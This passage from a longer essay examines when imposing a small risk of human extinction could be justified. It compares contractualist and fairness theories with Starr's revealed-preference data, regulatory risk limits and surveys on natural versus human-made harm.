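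Extinction makes compensation even harder. If the company owes money only to people it actually harms, nobody would be left to pay or receive it after extinction. The company could instead pay everyone in advance for the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth $10 million. A toast-maker who creates a one in a billion risk then owes each neighbour one cent, less than it would cost to deliver. A company that creates a 1 in 100 risk of extinction owes each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in total, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year.

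Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, and he asks when something overrides that right (quoted in Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*). His answer is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, residents of a shared building endanger each other slightly by making toast, and each of them gets to make toast in return. This differs from weighing total risk against total benefit, because a large gain to one resident can't excuse endangering another who gets nothing.

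A resident who hates toast is a problem for this approach, because she bears the risk of toasters and gains nothing from them. She probably gains if the practice is defined as the use of household appliances in general. But someone has to decide how broadly to define the practice, and if it includes all technology, the approach would permit almost any machine.

An extinction risk fits the model badly because other people don't get to endanger the company in return, and if they did, the total risk would grow. So the company would have to rely on the machine's benefits to justify the risk, and show that they reach everyone at risk.

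The kind of benefit may matter too. Knutsson compares a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital, slightly endangering pedestrians, with one who takes the same risk only to intensify someone's pleasure. The first trip seems right and the second unjustifiable. On this view, a machine that cured painful diseases would be easier to defend than one that made comfortable people happier.

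### Contractualism before and after the event

T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, lets people reject a principle only because of how it affects them, and compares their objections one at a time. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving a woman from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save the woman, even if billions of people had headaches, because none of them has an objection as strong as hers.

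Contractualism has two versions for cases where nobody knows who will suffer. In ex ante contractualism, the strength of a person's objection depends on her prospects before the event, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives her one thousandth of the objection she would have to certain death. Ex post contractualism bases objections on how things turn out, and so includes the complaints of those who die.

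Fried imagines a plan to give 10 million people a vaccine that kills one in every million who receive it. On average the plan will kill ten people, and the chance that it will kill at least one is 99.995%. Suppose the vaccine prevents a nonfatal illness that would otherwise keep everyone in bed for a week. For a person with 40 years left to live, the vaccine takes about 21 minutes off her life expectancy and spares her the week in bed. On the ex ante view, nobody has a reason to object. On the ex post view, someone will almost certainly die, and that person's objection is far stronger than anyone's objection to a week in bed. Ex post contractualism therefore forbids the vaccine, no matter how many people want it.

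If the illness would have killed 1,000 of the 10 million, both versions can allow the vaccine. Those who would die without it have as strong an objection as those who would die from it, and Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break ties.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In an example that Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Ex post contractualism favours the first, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick asks which vaccine would be best for any one child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to the child and the second an expected 9.99. The same is true for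 every child, so whoever chose the second vaccine could tell every family that the choice had been in their own child's interest.

Frick would reject a third vaccine that is sure to cure 999,000 of the children and sure to fail 1,000 others whose names are known, because those 1,000 have no chance of being cured. Rüger asks what would happen if a computer fault wiped the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of recovery, so anyone who holds the ex ante view has to accept the vaccine, even though the same children will die.

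The ex ante view may also be unable to explain why the families of the dead deserve anything afterwards. If the plan was justifiable to everyone beforehand, nobody seems to have a complaint left. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of risky social practices should receive compensation.

### When everyone shares the same fate

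Now suppose that the company's machine has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone.

| | Vaccine given to 10 million people | Machine that endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 99.995% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 80 million |
| Strongest objection before the event, as a share of the objection to certain death | 0.0001% | 1% |
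| Strongest objection after the event, discounted by the chance that anyone has it | 99.995% | 1% |

With the vaccine, someone will almost certainly die even though each person's risk is very small, which is why the two versions of contractualism disagree. The machine kills either everyone or nobody, so the chance that somebody dies equals each person's own chance of dying.

Whether the two versions then agree depends on how ex post contractualists treat outcomes that may never happen. Rüger thinks they should take into account how likely anyone is to end up with the complaint. The objection to the machine then has 1% of its full force, as it does before the event. Zameska describes a stricter version, which counts a possible outcome in full however improbable it is. That version would reject the machine whether the risk was 1 in 100 or one in a billion, and it would reject the toaster too.

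*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends another alternative, which discounts objections by the objective chance of harm and ignores what people know. If the machine's design already settles what it will do, this view seems to imply that each person has either no objection or the strongest possible one, and the company can't tell which when it has to decide.

The machine may be unacceptable even where the versions agree. A 1 in 100 chance of death reduces the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by nearly five months, compared with 21 minutes for the vaccine. The machine would have to offer her something better in return, such as a cure that added more than five months to her life. A farmer who gained nothing from it could reject it, unless someone else had a stronger objection to leaving it off.

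Suppose a woman is certain to die unless the machine is switched on. Her objection to leaving it off is about a hundred times as strong as anyone's objection to a 1 in 100 risk of death. If contractualists simply compare prospects one person at a time, they have to switch the machine on, which saves one life but causes an expected 80 million deaths.

Frick faces a milder form of this problem. He would rescue one trapped miner instead of making the mine safer for 100 others, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. If the work would protect 1,000 others and prevent 20 expected deaths, he concedes that the theory goes too far and that the total loss of life must also count. A contractualist could also reply that creating a risk is harder to justify than failing to rescue someone. But that reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm to protect the eight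 billion, not on the comparison of prospects.

### People who would never be born

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which concern harm to existing people. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody was distressed by it, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged.

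On this view, the machine would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but not the 500 trillion who might have followed them. The view therefore leaves out the future generations that dominate many consequentialist calculations. It implies that killing everyone would be only slightly worse than killing 99% of people, the opposite of what Parfit thought. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges the assumption that merely possible people have no claims of this kind.

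Leaving out future people also weakens the case for reducing small risks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that for a contractualist the strength of a person's claim depends largely on how much she herself can expect to gain. For a consequentialist who counts 500 trillion future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about 500 million lives, but it gives a living person with 40 years left only about 21 minutes of extra life in expectation.

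### Whether contractualism is cost-benefit analysis under another name

Fried argues that neither version of contractualism is a workable alternative to adding up burdens and benefits. The ex post version leads to what the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock", because almost any useful activity will kill someone, and that person can veto it. The ex ante version avoids gridlock, but people who don't know whether they will be lucky will usually prefer the policy with the greatest total benefit. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the same dilemma.

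Rüger's example of a villain with 26 hostages supports Fried. The villain will either kill one hostage or leave the other 25 with a slight but permanent disfigurement, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows who would die, contractualists protect her. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the disfigurements, so ex ante contractualists have to permit the killing. They would reach the opposite verdict if there were only a few hostages, so their verdict depends on how many people are affected.

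Many contractualists try to escape the dilemma by treating harms that are certain differently from harms that are not. Scanlon would interrupt a World Cup broadcast to rescue a man in severe pain under the transmission wires, however many millions were watching. But he would let a company build new transmission towers, with adequate precautions, although some workers will probably suffer injuries just as bad. Fried objects that no harm is ever certain, since even a loaded gun can misfire. She adds that whether a harm counts as certain depends on how one describes the act. A single dose of the vaccine will almost certainly kill nobody, but 10 million doses will almost certainly kill someone. This second objection does not apply to an extinction risk of 1 in 100, because the probability is the same for one person as for the whole population.

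Her claim about the ex ante version also assumes that the chances of gain and loss are spread fairly evenly. She thinks this is usually true of bodily harm, but grants that where it isn't, giving a veto to people who face disproportionate risks would be a real alternative to cost-benefit analysis. Morgan-Knapp (2015) is more optimistic. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* proposes that regulators permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it.

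The machine puts everyone at equal risk, but its benefits may be distributed unequally. Suppose the 1 in 100 risk costs each person the equivalent of $100,000, as before, and the machine brings $2 million each to one billion people and nothing to the other seven billion. The total gain is $2,000 trillion and the total cost is $800 trillion, so a cost-benefit analyst would approve. Morgan-Knapp's rule forbids it, because seven billion people can expect to lose. If the company shared the gains equally, everyone would receive $250,000, and a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction would be acceptable under both methods. Anyone who still objected that they hadn't consented would need an argument that doesn't depend on whether they can expect to gain or lose.

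## What levels of risk societies have accepted in practice

Nobody has asked everyone in the world whether they consent to a machine that might kill them, but people already live with cars, aircraft and power stations that kill some of them every year. If people in a country keep driving when the number of road deaths is known, the death rate may show how much risk they will accept, and for what benefit. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr, is the best-known attempt to work this out. Starr wanted a standard that governments could apply to large new technologies.

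### Starr's thousandfold difference

Starr assumed that accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths a society tolerates, and that these patterns last long enough to predict what it will tolerate next. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for each activity, so that he could compare an hour of skiing with an hour of flying. He then plotted these death rates against the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He measured the benefit of activities people choose by what participants spend on them, and the benefit of activities they can't easily avoid by what those activities contribute to average income.

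Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list Starr's three main findings. The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

Disease killed about one American in a hundred each year at the time. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is roughly one death per million hours lived. Starr observed that driving became safer per hour as more people took it up, and that its death rate settled slightly below that of disease. Since nearly everyone travelled by car, he thought this rate probably reflected how much danger society really judged the benefits to be worth. He also found that the risk from the Vietnam War, averaged over all Americans,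 was close to that from disease.

Starr's thousandfold difference is between voluntary and involuntary risks, so it doesn't distinguish the asteroid from the machine, which are both involuntary. He based his involuntary curve on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), which put nature on the same curve as technology. Even that shows little, because he assigned no benefit to natural hazards and, according to Otway and Cohen, placed their point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. The point had no obvious place on that axis, since people may benefit from living in an earthquake zone but not from the earthquakes.

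Measuring risk by the hour can also exaggerate how much more risk people accept from one activity than from another. Suppose a sport is 1,000 times as deadly per hour as living in a country with an electricity grid. Someone who plays it for nine hours a year faces about the same yearly risk from both, because she is exposed to the grid's risk for all 8,760 hours of the year.

### How much depends on the fitting

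Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with his own data. His cube rule came partly from coal mining, where more dangerous jobs paid more. They objected that miners' wages are mostly payment for ordinary work, and that danger accounts for at most a tenth of industrial pay. When they subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk.

The same wage data can fit both the cube rule and simple proportion. If one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4, the cube rule predicts that the second faces about 4.1 times the danger. If $2 of each wage is basic pay, the miners earn 50 cents and $2 for the danger, so simple proportion predicts 4 times. But for a technology with ten times the benefit, the cube rule would allow 1,000 times the risk and simple proportion only 10 times. Larger mines also paid more than small ones despite having fewer accidents,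 so danger can't have been the only thing that set wages.

| Data | Power of the benefit, according to Starr | Power after refitting | Accepted risk if the benefit doubles, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal miners' pay | 3 | About 1, without basic pay | About 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | About 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, without natural hazards | 3 | About 6 | About 64 times |

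The refitted curves also undermine the thousandfold difference, because they cross. Accepted voluntary risk rises with benefit to the power of 1.8, and accepted involuntary risk with benefit to the power of 6. If people accept 1,000 times as much voluntary risk as involuntary risk at one level of benefit, the gap closes once the benefit is about five times as large. Beyond that, they would accept more involuntary risk than voluntary. That would be strange, and Otway and Cohen don't claim it happens. They point out that so few data points can't really justify fitted curves, since moving a single point can change the result.

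Electricity's position on the risk-benefit plot depends heavily on how its benefit is estimated. Starr valued it at about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of national output per head, by estimating how much output would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries and got at most about $100. Neither figure is clearly wrong, because people would lose far more than their electricity bills if the power went off for good. But under the cube rule, a tenth of the benefit justifies only a thousandth of the risk. If electricity lay 1,000 times below the voluntary curve using Starr's figure, it would lie on that curve using the lower one.

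A simpler problem with the disease yardstick is that Americans were also getting richer. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, their disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. People may have bought cars because they could afford them, with little thought for how the risk compared with that of disease.

Otway and Cohen concluded that there is probably no simple mathematical law linking risk and benefit, but they thought personal control and the chance to avoid a danger matter a good deal to whether people accept it. They also noted that Starr had attached proper warnings to his results, which others often left out when they quoted him. So the record somewhat supports the idea that people tolerate more danger when they choose it, but hardly supports the figure of 1,000. Psychologists responded to Starr by asking people about risks directly in a 1978 survey, which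 Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) revisited in *What makes risk acceptable?*

### A separate factor for nature

Starr's method did not separate the origin of a risk from whether people chose it. In a 1980 doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering, *A risk comparison methodology for the assessment of acceptable risk*, Litai looked for ways to compare different kinds of risk. The conversion factors usually quoted from this work are about 100 for voluntary against involuntary risks and about 20 for natural against human-made ones, meaning that people would tolerate a natural risk about 20 times as large as an otherwise similar human-made one.

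Only the factor of 20 applies to the asteroid and the machine, because neither risk is voluntary. If the asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the machine's chance of doing so would have to be 1 in 200,000 to be equally acceptable. The asteroid would then cause 800,000 expected deaths and the machine 40,000. A government that adopted this factor would pay up to 20 times as much to prevent an expected death from the machine. In the earlier example, making the machine safe cost ten times as much per expected death as deflecting the asteroid, so the government would now deal with the machine first.

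The factor could easily reflect something other than origin. Human-made hazards are often newer than natural ones, and they usually bring someone a profit. If people dislike a chemical plant because its owners gain while the neighbours bear the danger, a comparison with floods might count this as a dislike of human-made risk. Multiplying the two factors implies that people would tolerate a voluntary natural risk 2,000 times as large as an involuntary human-made one. This counts the same objection twice if people dislike human-made risks partly because they are involuntary.

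It is also unclear what "accepting" a natural risk means. People in the Middle Ages had no way to find or deflect an asteroid, so their failure to do so isn't evidence that they preferred living with the risk to paying for telescopes. Exposure to a natural risk is evidence of what a society will tolerate only once the society can reduce the risk and decides not to.

### Nature as an official benchmark

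Regulators need numbers even if nobody can find a law of acceptable risk. Railway engineers often avoid this problem by relying on existing regulations and designs. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that if a new train's brakes achieve the deceleration that the regulations require, the risk counts as acceptable without further discussion. Engineers can also compare a new design with a similar one that people widely regard as safe enough, such as the station platform, which has hardly changed in more than 170 years. This is a modest form of revealed preference, since it applies an old judgement to something very similar. It can't be used for a machine that could kill everyone, because no similar machine has already been accepted as safe.

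When engineers have no suitable regulation or existing design, they can estimate the risk and compare it with a numerical limit. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes one such limit, called minimum endogenous mortality, which takes the lowest natural death rate as its benchmark. In rich countries this is the rate for children aged about 5 to 15, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not add noticeably to it. The calculation runs as follows:

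1. The lowest natural death rate is 2 in 10,000 a year, or 0.0002.
2. A person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems at once.
3. Each system may therefore add at most 0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

A single system at the limit raises a child's yearly risk of death by 5%, from 20 in 100,000 to 21 in 100,000. Twenty such systems would double it. If people depended on a hundred, each could meet the limit while together they raised the child's risk to six times the natural level. The benchmark isn't entirely natural either, since children's death rates depend on medicine. If better treatment halved the rate to 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would lower the risk allowed for a railway to 1 in 200,000, even though the trains were no more dangerous than before.

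The limit is very loose when applied to extinction. The company's machine, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone over a century, adds about 1 in a million to each person's yearly risk, which is about a tenth of the limit. A machine ten times as dangerous would just meet the limit, yet it would have about a 0.1% chance of ending humanity within a century. That is nearly as high as the probable upper bound on extinction risk from all natural hazards combined.

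The limit works for ordinary railways because it protects each individual, and accidents kill only a few people at a time. If ten million people each faced a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, about a hundred would die each year and the rest would go on travelling. The standard also sets a stricter limit for accidents that could kill very large numbers at once, so its designers did not care only about individual risk. But they were thinking of train crashes, and their calculation does not account for an event that kills everyone.

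Natural and artificial radiation do the same kind of damage, so limits on artificial radiation can be compared directly with natural exposure. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources such as rocks, radon gas and cosmic rays. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow, recommends a public limit of 1 millisievert a year from regulated artificial sources, not counting medical treatment. When it set this limit in 1990, it noted that natural sources other than radon deliver about the same dose. Its recommended limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years.

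The Commission roughly estimates that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer. If the risk is proportional to the dose, a year at the public limit adds 1 in 20,000 to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. A year of average natural radiation adds about 1 in 8,000, and a year at the workers' limit adds 1 in 1,000.

Governments restrict artificial radiation to less than half the natural level, while mostly leaving natural radiation alone. This may partly reflect a stricter moral standard for human-made risk, but it is also much cheaper to shield a reactor than to replace the granite under a town. Where natural radiation is cheap to reduce, as with radon seeping into houses, many governments do advise people to reduce it. Someone who cared only about expected deaths and costs could support much the same rules.

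Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed limits for nuclear power and then used the same approach for other major industrial risks. The limits varied because it considered some risks arguably easier to accept than others. Its best-known limits for tolerable risk of death were 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public living near a large plant. It based these limits mainly on the risks of other human activities. The limit for workers reflected the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and the limit for the public was close to the average risk of dying on the road at the time.

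These standards imply very different allowances for choice.

| Source | Risk that people choose, at least partly | Risk imposed on others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr | Voluntary activities | Involuntary activities | About 1,000 |
| Litai, as usually quoted | Voluntary risks | Involuntary risks | About 100 |
| International radiation limits | Workers: 20 millisieverts a year | Public: 1 millisievert a year | 20 |
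| British limits | Workers: 1 in 1,000 a year | Public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 |

The comparison is rough, because Starr measured average death rates by the hour while the regulators set yearly maximums. Workers also choose their risks less freely than skiers do, since most of them need the job. The ratio ranges from 10 to 1,000, which is too wide to establish how much choice matters, but all four rows show higher accepted risk where people have more choice.

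### "Nature exposes us to more"

People often use natural risks to defend human-made ones. In 2011 Wade Allison argued for drastically higher limits on radiation doses, partly by comparing them with natural background radiation. Hansson, in *Radiation protection*, replied that this argument and Allison's three others were fallacious. The others concerned radiotherapy, the body's defences against radiation, and Swedish rules on reindeer meat after the Chernobyl accident.

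Applied to a power station, the argument from background radiation would go like this:

1. People accept 2.4 millisieverts a year from nature.
2. The power station would add only 1 millisievert.
3. So people should accept the power station.

This is the sheer size fallacy again, applied to radiation from rocks instead of a meteorite. People would receive 2.4 millisieverts without the power station and 3.4 with it, so the choice depends on whether the electricity is worth the extra 1 millisievert and how that compares with other ways of generating it. In the passages that Curry reproduces, Hansson says that, strictly speaking, people mostly accept a risk as part of a package that includes benefits and perhaps other things that matter to the decision, rather than on its own. People put up with natural radiation as part of living on Earth, which gives very little reason to think a power station's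 radiation is acceptable.

Adding that natural things are acceptable because they are natural doesn't fix the argument. Hansson calls this the fallacy of naturalness. The fact that smallpox was natural is no reason to prefer it to vaccines. Opponents of technology make the same mistake if they reject something merely because people made it. They would need to identify a feature that human-made risks have and natural ones lack, such as a company's decision to risk other people's lives.

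Opponents of a risk can commit what Hansson calls the converse sheer size fallacy, which is rejecting a risk only because society has already rejected a smaller one. A country might ban a food colouring that causes one death in a million and still be right to allow an operation that kills one patient in a hundred, because the operation saves most of those who have it and the colouring only makes sweets brighter.

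Families move from low-radiation regions to high-radiation ones without asking about the difference, which can be more than 1 millisievert a year. A more careful defender of the power station could cite this as evidence that people regard such a dose as trivial, since moving is a real choice that adds to their risk. But these families get a new job or a house by the sea in return, and they can decide to stay where they are. Many have never heard of background radiation. Their behaviour suggests that an informed person might reasonably accept an extra millisievert for a good enough reason, but it doesn't show that a company may expose people to it without asking them.

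Comparisons with nature are sound when the natural risk is a real alternative. If a machine would stop an asteroid, the decision should account for the asteroid's risk, because that risk remains if the machine is rejected. Nature can also provide physical evidence about how dangerous something is, as when physicists cite cosmic rays in arguing that particle colliders are safe. A natural death rate can also serve as a ceiling. The railway calculation avoids the fallacy as long as staying below 1 in 100,000 is only one of the conditions a new system has to meet. Even when a company is within the limits, British regulators explicitly require it to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

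Comparing the sizes of risks does not settle who should decide whether to accept them. Hansson uses the term "technocratic fallacy" for the inference that scientists should decide whether a danger is acceptable because they can best measure it. An engineer may know better than anyone that a machine adds 1 in a million to everyone's yearly risk, but that gives her no special authority to accept the risk for the people who bear it.

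### Putting up with a risk and agreeing to it

Death rates show the level of risk people have put up with, but they are evidence of agreement only if people knew the risk and could have avoided it. Otway and Cohen doubted that people knew the risk, because people respond to how dangerous they think an activity is, which may differ from what accident statistics show. For example, someone who buys a plane ticket believing that flying is perfectly safe has not agreed to its actual risk.

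Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, pointed out that in a society built around cars and electricity, people may have few ways to do without either, at least in the short run. A commuter with no bus service, for example, has little choice but to accept the risk of driving. Even asking how much people would pay to keep such things involves a degree of coercion. Cole and Withey also doubted that anyone could identify a single socially acceptable level of risk, because societies rarely make decisions about risk separately from the project that brings it, such as a road or a power station.

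*Studies on quantitative risk acceptance criteria and comparative risks* found that technologies with the same benefits often have very different risks. If societies carefully weighed danger against benefit, they would have little reason to keep the more dangerous technology unless it was cheaper or better in some other way. The same work found that proposed limits on individual risk tend to fall at the lower end of the risks people already implicitly accept. The experts who proposed those limits evidently did not consider a risk acceptable just because society had been living with it.

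People also change their minds about which risks are acceptable. Americans drove for decades in cars without seat belts before their government required manufacturers to fit them. An analyst studying the records beforehand would have found a stable death rate and might have concluded that society accepted it. Many drivers later saw those deaths as needless. Even informed and lasting toleration doesn't make an activity permissible, since a majority may be content with a risk that falls on others. Starr's figure for the Vietnam War averages the danger over all of society, although soldiers, many of them conscripts, bore most of it.

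The record is even weaker evidence about extinction risk, because it comes only from societies that survived the risks they took. Based on Kennedy's odds, the Cuban Missile Crisis may have carried about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. Nearly everyone alive in 1962 put up with that risk, in the sense that they went to work and waited for news. But two governments had imposed it on them, and most of the world's people could not vote in either country.

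## Surveys and experiments on natural and human-made harm

Psychologists tried asking people about risks because death rates can't show whether people agreed to a risk or couldn't avoid it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey as closely as they could with 75 Americans recruited online.

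In both surveys, some participants scored each item's risk of death and others scored its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item 10 points, and an item that seemed twice as risky 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary and how new it was, how well scientists understood it and how much gut-level dread it caused.

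In 1978, people judged the risk too high in half of cases. The level of risk they said they would accept rose with the benefit, but the relationship was weak (the correlations were 0.31 and 0.42) and much less regular than the law Starr derived from accident records. In 2013, people judged the risk too high in only 26% of cases, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared.

### Dread, uncertainty and choice

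The nine ratings were strongly correlated. For example, a hazard that seemed new also tended to seem poorly understood. Fischhoff's team used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many such ratings, and found two: dread, which covers risks that seem deadly, catastrophic and frightening, and uncertainty, which covers risks that seem new, delayed and poorly understood.

Voluntariness was related to the factors differently in the repeat survey. The first two rows of the table show how strongly each factor correlated with a risk being involuntary, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation).

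| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntariness and uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Involuntariness and dread | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that uncertainty explains | 59% | 47% |
| Share of the variation in ratings that dread explains | 21% | 37% |

Participants in 1978 saw involuntary risks as unfamiliar but not especially dreadful, while participants in 2013 also tended to dread them. Two samples of about 75 people, one drawn from a liberal civic group, can't establish that Americans had come to care more about consent. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the comparison as qualitative.

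Their data also give little sign that people will accept less risk when it is involuntary. Dread predicted how risky an item seemed, but it didn't significantly predict how much risk people would accept. Participants who had scored the risks rated skiing the most voluntary of all 30 items and nuclear power the least. Yet they said skiing would have to be about 12 times safer to be acceptable, and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer. Starr would have predicted the reverse. Only 33 people were in that group, so a few extreme answers may have distorted the skiing figure.

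A bigger limitation for comparing natural and imposed risks is that none of the 30 items was a natural hazard. For *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999) asked 68 people to rate the danger that five natural hazards and 28 technological ones posed to natural environments. On average, participants rated the natural hazards as a moderate risk. But a flood and a pesticide also damage different things at different speeds, and people know more about one than the other, so researchers have to hold the harm fixed to isolate the effect of origin.

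### Deaths from terrorism, disasters and traffic

In a study published in 2009, W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, asked a representative sample of Americans to make a series of choices between preventing different kinds of death, with traffic deaths as the benchmark. According to Vanderbilt Law School, people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster, and about as highly as preventing a traffic death.

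Viscusi's respondents did not put terrorism deaths well above traffic deaths, as they should have if they cared about malice or consent. A terrorist means to kill people who never agreed to any danger, while most fatal crashes are accidents among people who chose to travel by car. The responses seem to fit a rule that deaths caused by people count double, since people cause both kinds of death, but terrorism and traffic have almost nothing else in common.

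Respondents to Viscusi's survey may have had a separate reason to value traffic safety, which is that they drive. The survey appears to be the one that *National survey evidence on disasters and relief* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2006) describes, which 1,077 adults completed in April 2006. Respondents were told that just under 40,000 people a year die in vehicles in the United States, and that natural disasters kill over 100 a year on average. With a population of about 300 million, the yearly risk is roughly 1 in 7,500 from traffic and 1 in 3 million from disasters. Terrorism would kill fewer than 1 in 100,000 people a year even if the attacks of September 11, 2001 happened annually. Self-interest may therefore have raised the value respondents placed on preventing traffic deaths by about as much as dread or anger raised the value they placed on preventing terrorism deaths. If so, the match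 between the two values is a coincidence and not evidence of a single premium for human causes.

Respondents may also have given natural disasters less weight because they had less sympathy for the victims. Viscusi suggested that this sympathy is reduced by moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay for the damage. Four-fifths of the people in the 2006 survey wanted the government to help disaster victims, but only a third wanted it to help those in high-risk areas. Someone who thinks a family should not have built its house on a hurricane-prone coast is blaming the family for its choice, which has little to do with whether nature or people caused the storm.

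Viscusi's factor of two may not apply to extinction. Nobody can avoid a large enough asteroid by moving inland, so a discount for people who chose to live in danger wouldn't apply. People also wouldn't be much safer from the asteroid than from a machine that could cause extinction. If those differences explain the factor of two, it would shrink or vanish when everyone shares the risk.

Economists who advise governments have considered placing a higher value on preventing deaths from terrorism. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) put the usual value of small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death at about $6.5 million. Many of the estimates behind that figure come from studies of dangerous jobs. The researchers thought the value might double for terrorism, because people may see it as more dreaded and ambiguous, and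 as less voluntary and controllable. A natural hazard, such as an asteroid strike, could have all of those features as well.

### The same harm from a different cause

A cleaner design describes one harm and changes only what caused it. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, did this in four experiments. People judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds an oil spill killed, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Once the researchers controlled for how people felt about the situation, no statistical difference remained in how they judged the outcomes.

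Participants in these experiments were evaluating the outcome, not just the behaviour behind it. Taken literally, their answers contradict the consequentialist premise that the same deaths are equally bad whatever causes them. But a participant who thinks the birds' deaths are equally sad in both cases may also be angry at the oil company, and may use whatever scale she is given to express that anger. Researchers could tell which she meant by asking separately how bad the outcome was and how wrongly anyone acted.

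In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes, each pair with one natural and one human-made cause. In one pair, a person suffers equally severe burns from lightning or from stepping on a live cable. Participants said which event they would prefer if one had to happen to them, and which seemed scarier, more dangerous, worse, more likely and more unfair.

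| Harm | Natural cause | Human-made cause | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach | Tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| Severe rash | Poison ivy | Formaldehyde | 131 | 42 | 9 |
| Broken leg | Hiking | Car accident | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano | Power plant accident | 115 | 58 | 9 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite | Stabbing | 114 | 42 | 26 |
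| Electrical burns | Lightning | Power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
| Food poisoning | Organic restaurant | Fast food | 79 | 69 | 37 |
| 30 elderly deaths | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

In every pair, more people chose the natural version than the human-made one. Across all answers, people chose the natural version 56% of the time and the human-made version 14% of the time, and had no preference 31% of the time. A test on each person's ten answers found a statistically significant preference for natural causes in 97 of the 185 people, compared with about nine expected by chance. Nobody showed a significant preference for human-made causes.

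The harms in each pair differ in more than their cause, though. People may prefer a sunburn from the beach because they would rather spend the day there than in a tanning salon. A stabbing victim has to worry that the attacker will come back. Many participants also seem to have ignored the instruction that the two harms were equally severe, since 117 said that breaking a leg in a car accident was worse than breaking it on a hike, and only 24 said the reverse. Such differences do not explain the answers about burns as easily, because 127 people found lightning scarier than the power line and only 27 found it less scary, yet most of those with a preference still chose lightning.

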